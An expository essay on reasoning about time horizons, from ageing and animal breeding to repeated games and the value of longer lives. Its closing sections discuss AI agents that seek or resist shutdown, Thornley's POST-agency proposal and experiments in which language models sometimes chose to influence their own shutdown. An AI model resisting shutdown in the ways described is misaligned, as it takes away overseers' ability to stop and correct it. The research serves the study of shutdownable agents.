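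Shavit and Carstensen (2020), in *Age Associated With Preference for More and Emotionally Meaningful Information*, offered 262 people aged 18 to 93 a choice of four imaginary activities. Before choosing, they could open any of 12 cells in a grid to read about each activity's emotional benefits and its benefits for the future. Earlier research had found that older people look up less information before deciding, which researchers attributed to saving mental effort. In this study, older people looked up more information than younger people did, and favoured information about emotional benefits. This is good evidence that they were not just saving effort. But information about future benefits is also less useful to someone with less time left, so unchanged goals could again explain the preference.

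The theory does less well on a stronger test, which is whether people who feel that their time is short also have better emotional well-being. Many studies measure the feeling that time is short with a questionnaire that Carstensen and Frieder Lang developed. Chu and Carstensen report that in several of these studies, people who saw less time ahead were no better off emotionally and paid no more attention to positive things, and in some cases they were worse off. *The influence of age on emotion-regulatory strategies*, a review of research on older workers, found only partial and indirect support, because the researchers inferred changes in goals from differences between age groups without measuring how much time people thought they had.

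Researchers have also used "emotionally meaningful goal" to mean different things. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed studies published since 1992 and found that the term most often meant preferring positive things to negative ones, and sometimes meant preferring close relationships. These two preferences can conflict, since sitting with a dying friend is meaningful but unpleasant. The evidence that people prefer familiar company when they expect an ending is therefore stronger than the evidence that a shorter future makes them happier.

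### Breeding when little time is left

Animals sometimes put more effort into breeding as their chances of surviving fall, which biologists call *terminal investment*. The name can be misleading, because the animal further reduces its own chances of surviving to have more offspring now.

Suppose a bird can breed cautiously, raising two chicks with an 80% chance of surviving to the next season, or go all out, raising three with a 30% chance. If $V$ is the number of chicks it can expect to raise from next season onwards, going all out is better when

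$$3 + 0.3V > 2 + 0.8V ,$$

which means when $V$ is below 2. In its last possible season, $V$ is zero and it should go all out. The season before, $V$ is 3, so it should be cautious and can expect 4.4 chicks instead of 3.9. But if it falls ill and both survival chances are halved for that season, caution gives it 3.2 chicks and going all out gives it 3.45. Illness can therefore bring the change forward. No bird needs to know when it will die, since natural selection can favour a response to old age or illness.

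Old parents that work harder are weak evidence for this idea, because they may be more experienced, or may have lived long because they were already strong. An experiment by Alberto Velando, Hugh Drummond and Roxana Torres (2006) is more convincing. They triggered an immune response in male blue-footed boobies, a long-lived seabird, without infecting them, and the old males increased their breeding effort. But in other experiments, sick animals have bred less. That can also be the best response if rest improves an animal's chances of survival enough, so we can't make a firm prediction from the theory without measuring those chances.

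### How a known end can undo cooperation

The worker and the bird only have to adjust their own plans, but an end date can do more damage when the value of a choice depends on what someone else will do later.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers below are the points a player gets in one of the two games from the experiment in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005).

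| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 75 | 10 |
| Player defects | 100 | 45 |

Defecting gets a player 25 more points if the other cooperates and 35 more if the other defects. So in a single round, two players who care only about these points both defect and get 45 each, although both would prefer the 75 they would get if both cooperated.

Playing repeatedly does not solve the problem if both players know how many rounds there will be, even though a player can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose they know there will be four. Neither can punish a defection in the fourth round, so both defect. In the third, each knows that the fourth will bring 45 points whatever happens now. Adding 45 to every number in the table does not change which choice is better, so both defect again. In the second round they add 90 to every number and in the first 135, with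 the same result. They end up with 180 points each instead of 300. The same argument applies to a thousand rounds.

Backward induction requires more here than in the food example, where the agent had to predict only its own choices. In the first round, each player has to be sure that the other will defect in the fourth round, that in the third round the other will expect her to do the same, and so on. If the other player cooperates in the first round, she has evidence that the other does not reason as she assumed.

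Selten's *The chain store paradox* (1978) made the conclusion harder to accept. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. A competitor that stays out gets 1 and leaves the chain with 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives both 2, or start a price war, which gives both nothing. Fighting early to frighten off the rest seems the obvious strategy. Even if the chain had to fight in the first 11 towns, keeping competitors out of the other nine would bring it 45, compared with 40 for sharing all 20.

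Backward induction rules this out. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it would share the market, and the competitor therefore enters. The competitor in the nineteenth town knows that a fight there could not affect the twentieth, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten accepted the logic but said he would still fight early entrants if he were running the chain. He concluded that explaining how people behave requires a theory of limited rationality.

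The economist Robert Rosenthal argued in 1981 that each player should treat such a game as its own decision problem, assigning probabilities to the others' later choices and working backwards from them. A fight costs the chain 2 now and gains it 3 for each later competitor that stays out as a result. The chain should therefore fight if it expects this to keep out more than two-thirds of a competitor on average. With 15 towns to come, a small drop in each competitor's chance of entering would be enough. In the nineteenth town, fighting would have to raise the chance of keeping out the last competitor by more than about 67 percentage points. Rosenthal's proposal makes early fights reasonable, but it does not explain where the probabilities should come from.

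### Ways to keep cooperation going

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson (1982) showed that a small doubt about the other player can be enough. Suppose a player thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. To make things as bad as possible, suppose that otherwise the other always defects. In a game of $n$ rounds, she can defect throughout, or cooperate until the other defects or the last round comes. Cooperating gains her $30(n-1)$ points against a cooperative partner and loses her 35 against a defector, so it is better when

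$$0.05 \times 30\,(n-1) > 0.95 \times 35 ,$$

which requires at least 24 rounds. With a 10% chance, 12 rounds are enough.

Kreps and his colleagues add that selfish players then have a reason to imitate cooperative ones, since defecting early would reveal that they are selfish. In their model, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that does not depend on the game's length, so in a long enough game players cooperate in most rounds and defect mainly near the end. The same kind of doubt can make the chain's early price wars worthwhile if competitors think that it might enjoy fighting.

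Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna (1985) found another way to sustain cooperation, for games with more than one stable outcome in the last round. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma can also walk away, which leaves both with nothing. Both defecting is still stable, because neither player gains by changing her choice alone. Both walking away is stable too, since neither can earn anything once the other has left. In a game of two rounds, the players can agree to cooperate in the first and defect in the second, unless either has cheated, in which case both walk away. Keeping the agreement gives a player 75 + 45 = 120 points, and cheating gives her 100 + 0 = 100. In longer games with stable outcomes that differ enough for every player, this method can support nearly any result that gives each player more than the minimum the others can force on her.

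The threat's weakness is that walking away hurts both players. After someone has cheated, both would prefer to overlook it and take 45 points each. If they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters anyone.

A random end removes the last round on which the argument depends. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability $\delta$, and that both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good. Cooperating is worth $75/(1-\delta)$, while defecting at once is worth $100 + 45\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good if

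$$\delta \ge \frac{100-75}{100-45} \approx 0.45 .$$

If $\delta$, the chance of another round, is ½, the game will almost certainly end within 100 rounds, but that chance is enough to deter cheating in every round.

Jacques Crémer (1986) showed that people with fixed terms can cooperate if their terms overlap. Suppose a partnership has four members who each serve four years, and one retires every year. Working hard lowers a member's own payoff by 3 units but adds 2 to every member's payoff, including hers. If all four joined and left together, hard work would unravel like cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and everyone would get nothing.

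With staggered terms, the three younger members can work while the oldest does not. A member gets 3 units in each of her first three years and 6 in her last. If any of the younger three shirks, everyone stops working for good. A member in her third year gets 9 units over her remaining time if she works and 4 if she shirks, and the younger two would lose even more by shirking. Each member knows exactly when she will leave, but the partnership has no last year. If the members learned that it would close on a certain date, the problem would return.

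Roy Radner proposed in 1986 that players may be content with a total close to the highest they could get, as Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) recount in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If two players cooperate for 100 rounds, each gets 7,500 points. A player who defects in the last round while the other cooperates gets only 25 more, a gain of a third of one percent. Players who ignore gains that small can cooperate for a long time, but in a two-round game the same 25 points would be a gain of a sixth.

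### Fixed and random ends in the laboratory

People might cooperate more in games with a random end because they expect to play for longer. To rule this out, Dal Bó compared games with the same expected length. In some sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round determined whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was ½ or ¾, which gives an average of two or four rounds. In other sessions, the players knew the game would last exactly two or four rounds. He also ran single-round games. None of the 390 students played two games with the same partner, and he paid them according to their points.

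The table shows how often they cooperated once they had some practice, averaged over two versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Length of game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at two rounds | 13% | 7% | | |
| Random, two on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Fixed at four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random, four on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

In games of a single round, players cooperated about 10% of the time, much as they did in the last round of games of fixed length. The difference in the first round is the most informative, because players in the fixed-length and random-end games could then expect the same number of rounds. In a separate test, 93% of people guessed that a game with a random end would last no longer than its average length, so overestimating the length does not explain the result.

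Dal Bó's second version paid 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, with the other payoffs unchanged. By the same formula, cooperation then requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.54, so a continuation chance of ½ is slightly too low, though it is enough in the first version. At that chance, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in the first version and 3% in the second. This closely matches the theory, but the first version also pays more for cooperating, which might have encouraged people who made no such calculation. Even when the chance was ¾, which is enough in both versions, both players defected in nearly half of all rounds. This is also consistent with the theory, because a random end makes cooperation possible but always defecting is still a stable way to play.

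Earlier experiments had given less clear results. Dal Bó describes two by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan. One found more cooperation in the first round when the game was more likely to continue, but the other found no steady increase. In both, the students played against the experimenter, and their pay was not proportional to their points.

### How cooperation unravels with practice

If people learn to reason backwards, they should defect earlier as they gain experience of games with a fixed end. Some experiments found that they did, and others found the opposite. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed data from five of these experiments, including Dal Bó's, and ran a new one in which students played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner.

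They found that players gradually learn *threshold strategies*, cooperating up to a certain round as long as the other player does, and defecting from then on. In the five earlier experiments, 52% of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 79% in the last. Beginners often defect early and then try to return to cooperation. As they learn not to do this, the first defection comes later on average, even though experienced players also move their final switch to defection to an earlier round. These two opposing changes explain why the earlier studies seemed to disagree.

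The best reply to someone who will defect from round five is to defect from round four, so players should start defecting earlier as they play more games. Among pairs who cooperated in the first round of the easier eight-round game, the most common round for the first defection moved only about one round earlier for every ten games played.

Embrey and colleagues also tested the common belief that people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason that many steps back from the end. They used a harder game, with a large temptation to defect and a large loss for anyone who cooperates alone, and an easier game in which both were smaller. For each game they calculated a break-even belief, assuming that the other player will either cooperate until someone defects or always defect. The break-even belief is the probability of the first strategy at which a player would expect to do equally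 well by following either one. The table shows how often people cooperated in the later games.

| Game | Break-even belief | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, four rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Harder, eight rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easier, four rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easier, eight rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle games have the same break-even belief, but one is twice as long. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, so longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. Three sessions of each game may be too few to detect a modest effect of length itself.

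To see what would happen with much more practice, they fitted a model of learning to each student and simulated a thousand games. In the easier eight-round game, the simulated students still cooperated in the early rounds, though less and less, while in the other three games cooperation soon fell below 10%. When the simulated students from the easier eight-round game played the harder one, their cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games, so the payoffs mattered more than who was playing. Removing the most cooperative students from the simulations had only a limited effect. This gives some support to Kreps and his colleagues' explanation, but suggests that a few cooperative people are not the main reason cooperation lasts. Radner's idea fits somewhat better, because in the easier eight-round game the popular strategies that were not the best earned only slightly less than the best one.

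Embrey and colleagues also cite experiments by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, who concluded that the argument from backward induction weakens when players can react quickly. If the other player can respond within a second, a player who defects first gains for only that second, and so has little reason to defect long before the end.

### Knowing alone and knowing together

Suppose a game has a ¾ chance of continuing after each round. Two players who always cooperate get 300 points each on average. Now suppose someone draws the length beforehand and announces it. The games are no shorter on average, but if both players reason backwards from the last round, they each get only 45 points a round, or 180 on average.

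A single agent cannot lose from such an announcement, because it can always ignore it. If the agent choosing between the familiar and the untried option learns that only four choices remain, it can skip a pointless trial. Each of the two players could also ignore the announcement, but doing so would be worthwhile only if she expected the other to ignore it too. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas what they thought their partners would do. The participants' beliefs were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a fixed end than in games without one. A player who defects as a known end approaches is therefore often responding correctly to what the other is about to do.

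The harm comes from the other player also knowing when the game will end. If only one player knew which round was the last, she could take 100 points instead of 75 in that round, and the other would have cooperated up to that point as usual. Similarly, learning when she would die made the woman with 56 units of wealth worse off than having an annuity only because the insurer learned it too. If she alone knew, she could spend everything at once if she had one period left, and buy the annuity if she had four.

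## Comparing lives of different lengths

The woman with 56 units of wealth could plan around the date of her death but could not change it. People often can change theirs, by having an operation, giving up smoking or taking a dangerous job. Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments. One would give her three more years at a quality of 10 each, and the other five at a quality of 5. The yearly scores add up to 30 and 25, so the shorter life looks better. If we add 5 to every year's score, the totals become 45 and 50, and the longer life looks better, although the years themselves are the same.

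### Why the zero point matters

Economists usually treat a constant like this as harmless, and it is when every life on offer lasts $T$ years, because adding $a$ to each year adds $aT$ to every total. But if one life lasts three years and the other five, it adds $3a$ to the first total and $5a$ to the second, so the ranking reverses once $a$ is more than 2.5.

Expected utility theory can still rank whole lives of any length, including gambles between them. But if the patient's lifetime objective is a sum over years, she also has to decide which quality counts as zero, and for that she has to compare living through a year with not living through it. The *neutral level* is the quality at which neither is better. If it is $N$, a life whose years have qualities $u_t$ is worth

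$$\sum_t (u_t - N) .$$

The longer life is better for the patient if the neutral level $N$ is below $-2.5$. Adding 5 to every score amounts to lowering $N$ from 0 to $-5$, which is a substantial claim about which years are worth living.

Weighting each year by the chance of being alive, as Yaari did, does not solve the problem when the patient's choice changes that chance. Under these weights, every year after her death has a value of zero, so zero on her scale must be the neutral level.

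### Utility functions that make every year a burden

Comparing lives of different lengths can easily go wrong, as the agent with 64 units of food shows. Suppose it has logarithmic utility, can choose how many periods to live, and divides its food equally among them. Living $n$ periods gives it $n\ln(64/n)$, which is highest at 24 periods. If we measure the same food in units half the size, the agent has 128 units, and its best lifetime is 47 periods. If we use units a hundred times larger than the original, it has 0.64 units, and its best lifetime is one period. The answer changes because the logarithm of 1 is zero, which makes a meal of one unit neutral whatever the size of the unit.

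The power functions that Groneck and colleagues used are worse when $\theta$ is above 1, as it is in much of macroeconomics. With $\theta=2$, the utility of eating $c$ is $-1/c$, which rises with $c$ but is always negative. Total utility over $n$ periods is $-n^2/64$, which falls as $n$ grows, so the agent should die as soon as it can.

The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, repair this by adding a constant $b$ to the utility of every year:

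$$u(c) = b + \frac{c^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta} .$$

With $\theta=2$ and $b=½$, a meal of 2 units is neutral, and the agent does best by living 16 periods and eating 4 units in each.

Hall and Jones asked whether Americans were right to spend a growing share of their income on health. They chose $b$ to match estimates of how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. In their main calculation, they used these estimates to value the life of someone in her late thirties at about 3 million dollars.

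As a rough example, suppose a woman consumes 40,000 dollars a year, has 40 years left, does not discount the future and has $\theta=2$. If her life is worth 3 million dollars, each year is worth 75,000. An extra year adds $b-1/c$ to her utility and an extra dollar adds $1/c^2$, so a year is worth $bc^2-c$ dollars. This equals 75,000 if her neutral level of consumption is about 13,900 dollars a year. Doubling her consumption to 80,000 dollars a year would raise the value of an extra year about fivefold, to 380,000 dollars, because an extra dollar would matter much less to her and an extra year would matter slightly more. Hall and Jones therefore conclude that people should spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer, and they project that the best share for the United States will probably exceed 30% by the middle of the century.

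The constant solves the problem of negative utility for people with ordinary American incomes, but it is a poor measure of the neutral level. Most people in the world consume less than 13,900 dollars a year, and few of them would agree that they would be better off dead. The estimates behind $b$ come from small risks people take in a rich country, so they are weak evidence about lives at a quarter of that income.

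### How much an extra year adds

Ponthiere points out in *Lifetime Well-Being* that, once the neutral level is fixed, a plain sum gives a year of a given quality the same value whether it goes to a newborn or to a 90-year-old. The philosopher John Broome holds that longevity has value if it is better to divide a fixed amount of time among fewer lives. A plain sum gives one life of 80 years the same value as two lives of 40 years of the same quality.

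Broome considers adding to the value of every year in proportion to the length of the whole life. Many projects take a long time, so each year may be worth more as part of a longer life. Suppose each year is worth 5, plus 0.01 for every year the life lasts. One life of 80 years is then worth 464, and two lives of 40 years are worth 432 together. But an 81st year adds more value (6.6) than a 41st (5.8), which is awkward for anyone who thinks that a doctor with one extra year to give should prefer the younger patient.

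Ponthiere also describes several alternatives to a sum. The table applies these and the average to the patient's two treatments, and shows what happens if someone with three years at 10 gets a fourth year at 9.

| How to value a life | Three years at 10 | Five years at 5 | Effect of a fourth year at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 25 | Better (39) |
| Average | 10 | 5 | Worse (9.75) |
| Product | 1,000 | 3,125 | Better (9,000) |
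| Worst year | 10 | 5 | Worse (9) |
| Best year | 10 | 5 | No change (10) |
| Best year plus last year | 20 | 10 | Worse (19) |

The product makes it harder for good years to compensate for a terrible one, since a single year at zero reduces the whole life to zero. But a year raises the product only if it scores above 1, so the ranking can depend on the units. Dividing every score by ten changes the two lives' products from 1,000 and 3,125 to 1 and 0.03, and the shorter life then ranks higher. Rescaling the scores or adding a constant to every year does not change rankings based on the average, the worst year, or the best year plus the last. But all three measures imply that the patient should refuse a fourth year nearly as good as the others, which is hard to believe.

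### Is death bad for the person who dies?

The patient cannot work out her neutral level from these rules. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we are not dead while we exist and we no longer exist once we are dead. In a weak form, this means that being dead is neither good nor bad and so counts as zero. Someone who accepts only this still has a reason to want another year if it would be above her neutral level. In a stronger form, it means that a longer life is no better than a shorter one, so the patient need not care whether she gets three years or five. Epicurus himself said that a wise person chooses the most pleasant time rather than the longest, just as she chooses the most pleasant food rather than the largest amount. That sounds closer to judging a life by its average.

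In his essay *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that something can be bad for a person even if she never experiences it. He imagined an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him as contented as a well-fed infant. The man does not mind his condition, but it is still a misfortune compared with the life he would otherwise have had. Nagel thought death is likewise bad because it deprives a person of the good things in the life she would have gone on to live. In terms of a sum, she loses the total of $u_t - N$ over those years, so death harms her only if that total is positive.

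Nagel thought that experience is good in itself, whatever its contents, so life can be worth living even when the bad outweighs the good. If a score of 0 means that the good and the bad balance, the neutral level is then below 0. A neutral level of $-3$ would be low enough for the patient to choose the longer life. Nagel did not think that mere survival was good. He expected most people to be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma that ends in death twenty years later. If he was right, a year in a coma is neutral, and the patient can find her neutral level by asking how bad a conscious year would have to be before she would rather spend it in a coma.

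The Roman poet Lucretius pointed out that nobody minds having missed the time before they were born. A sum over a lifetime treats that time like the time after death, since neither adds anything. Nagel replied that a person could have lived longer than she did, but that anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. Parfit's example of the hospital patient suggests another answer. If people care less about pain once it is over, they may also care less about pleasures they missed in the past than about those they would miss in the future.

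### Reasons to go on living

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams observed that many desires are conditional on being alive. A woman may want a good dinner tomorrow if she is still alive, but this desire gives her no reason to stay alive. Other desires are *categorical*, meaning they do not assume she will be alive. If she wants to finish her novel or see her daughter grow up, she has a reason to go on living, and death is bad for her because it would prevent these things.

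If Williams is right, no single level of comfort is neutral for everyone. A painful year could be well worth living for the novelist, and a pleasant one might have no value for a person who has no categorical desires left. A hedonist would disagree about the second person, since the year would feel just as good even if that person had no reason to look forward to it.

Williams also argued that living for ever would be bad. His example is Elina Makropulos, from a play by Karel Čapek, who has been 42 for 300 years because she takes an elixir. She has become cold and bored, and she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thought anyone in her position would face a dilemma. If her character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to someone with that character. If it changes enough to keep her interested, the life ahead will no longer satisfy the desires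 that made her want to go on. Williams therefore thought that a person can die too early, even though it would be bad for her never to die.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that not all pleasures wear out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may not want to climb it again, but people return to music, good food and friends throughout their lives, and could do so indefinitely if they left enough time in between. This is a good answer to the claim that boredom is inevitable. Williams could still say that wanting good food while one is alive is only a conditional desire, but many people seem to look forward to such things as part of what they live for. The other half of Williams's dilemma also looks too strong, because people's values change during ordinary lives and they still care about their futures.

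### Agents for which death is worth zero

The same problem arises in a simpler form in formal models of artificial agents, because a designer chooses the scale of rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, and a related agent that knows exactly how its environment works. In the paper's model, an agent dies when it stops receiving observations. If the probabilities of everything it might observe next add up to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 is its probability of dying.

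Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected reward treats death in this sense exactly as it would treat an inescapable state with zero reward in every period. The zero follows from adding up rewards only while the agent observes anything, so nobody has to write it into the agent.

Whether the agent chooses death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either get a reward of 0.6 in every period or die at once. It stays alive, because 0.6 is more than the zero it gets from death. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent gets $-0.4$ in every period it lives, so it chooses to die. More generally, if rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain immediate death whenever it can get anything positive by staying alive. If all rewards are negative, it takes certain death whenever it can. In models without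 death, the shift would not change the agent's choices. A designer can avoid the problem by including death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others, which amounts to choosing a neutral level.

Martin and colleagues suggest that a death-seeking agent might be a safeguard, because it would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They accept that such an agent could be dangerous in other ways, and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be hard. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) adds that such an agent would be fairly safe but not very useful, since it would shut itself down instead of doing its work.

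An agent that has to learn about its environment can also misjudge its chances of survival. Suppose it starts out thinking that it is equally likely to face no danger or a 10% chance of dying in each period. After surviving 50 periods, it gives the dangerous case a probability of only about 0.5%, even if that case is true. Only its own death would be evidence against safety, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the course it follows eventually falls to zero. But if it has always avoided a cliff, it may still believe that jumping would kill it.

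### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes designing artificial agents that do not compare lives of different lengths, so that they do not resist being shut down. An agent that can compare every short life with every long one will seldom be exactly indifferent between them. Even if it were, a small improvement to the long life would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and a small improvement to the short life would give it a reason to seek shutdown.

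Thornley would therefore train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. An agent that wants paperclips would prefer ten in two steps to nine in two steps, but it would have no preference between ten in two steps and a thousand in three. In effect, it accepts the stronger form of Epicurus's view. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference chooses at random. This differs from valuing the two runs equally, because no improvement to either would create a preference. The agent also doesn't need a neutral level, because adding a constant to the value of every step cannot change a comparison between runs of equal length.

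Outside simple tests, an agent is never certain how long it will run, so it chooses between gambles. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that resists shutdown loses a paperclip but is much more likely to get a second step.

| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
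| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because this gives it one more paperclip for either length.

His proof has three main steps:

1. The agent has no preference between gambles whose possible lengths do not overlap. This follows from its preferences about single runs and some further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.
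2. An agent with no preference between several outcomes will not pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who has no preference between the flavours on a wheel at an ice cream shop will not bribe the seller to favour one of them.
3. The agent therefore never pays to shift probability from one length to another. If allowing shutdown is at least as good as resisting for every possible length, and better for at least one, it allows shutdown.

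The conclusion applies only where resisting shutdown would set back the agent's goals. Thornley thinks it nearly always would, because the agent could have used the time or energy to pursue them, but he discusses some exceptions. An agent might happen to build its factory on top of the shutdown button. It might also see successful resistance as a sign of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips if it succeeds. He replies to the first case that people can provide several ways of shutting the agent down, and to the second that succeeding with little effort would be an even better sign of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting.

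Critics might also worry that someone could exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences through a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and keeping to it. Bratman argues that rationality requires agents to keep to their plans, but Thornley's answer depends only on whether designers can train the agent to do so.

To make such agents useful, Thornley adds further conditions under which an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose it can earn its user 1 dollar in the first step, or invest and earn 3 dollars in the second. Investing earns 1 dollar less if the run lasts one step and 2 dollars more if it lasts two, so the agent invests. It would invest even with a 99% chance of being shut down before the second step, when investing would earn 3 cents on average instead of a dollar.

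The agent's plans are at least stable. If it may run for any number of steps up to $n$, and a dollar counts equally in runs of every length, then a dollar at step $t$ has weight $n-t+1$, the number of possible run lengths that reach step $t$. These weights do not change as the agent gets older, so they meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition.

### What the tests have found

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the training method. An agent collects coins on a small grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times and earns less for choosing an episode length it has already chosen often. It cannot remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can in that time. The method worked well in simple agents.

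*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural networks on new grids and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 means choosing evenly between the lengths, the grid agents scored about 0.75. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than agents with ordinary training did. Training lowered the average probability Qwen gave the longer runs from 99.5% to 49%.

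In a harder test, the language models could take a gamble that made a longer run more likely but lowered their score for a run of any length. Neither model had trained on gambles.

| | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before training | After training | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

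The training clearly carried over to new problems, but a probability of 23% to 30% is far from the "never" in Thornley's proof. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for every length, so part of its improvement may be a general aversion to such options. Qwen's behaviour was closer to the theory. It was nearly indifferent when influencing shutdown carried no penalty, which shows how much the proposal depends on resistance carrying one. These were multiple-choice questions about points, so they are weak evidence about how a more capable agent would act when it could really prevent its own shutdown.

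### The cost of ignoring length

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. In his example, an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and collect two. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects 1.5 coins on average instead of 2. If the longer run offered 1,000 coins, the agent would still choose the shorter one half the time and lose about 500 on average, and this loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins.

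Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer for not having paid. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar case, about paying someone to protect a parked car, and replies that the reasoning fails there because the owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than not pay and have a broken one. His agent has no such preference between lengths, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But this does not answer Thorstad, who objects that the agent does worse by the standards of the people it works for. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they do not use it, because an agent that did well by that measure would have to prefer longer runs.

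Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An agent that normally prefers to keep running may likewise prefer to stop once people ask it to, because it takes the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, or because it cares about what they want. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that don't care enough about what people want, so the disagreement is partly about how likely such agents are.

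A person with these preferences would refuse to spend a dollar on a medicine that would give her another twenty years. That would be absurd for her, but an agent's users can often decide how long to run it, and then its neutrality does them little harm. It harms them more when the agent has to keep itself running. For instance, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a robot with these preferences would not spend a minute recharging just to be able to work for the rest of the day.
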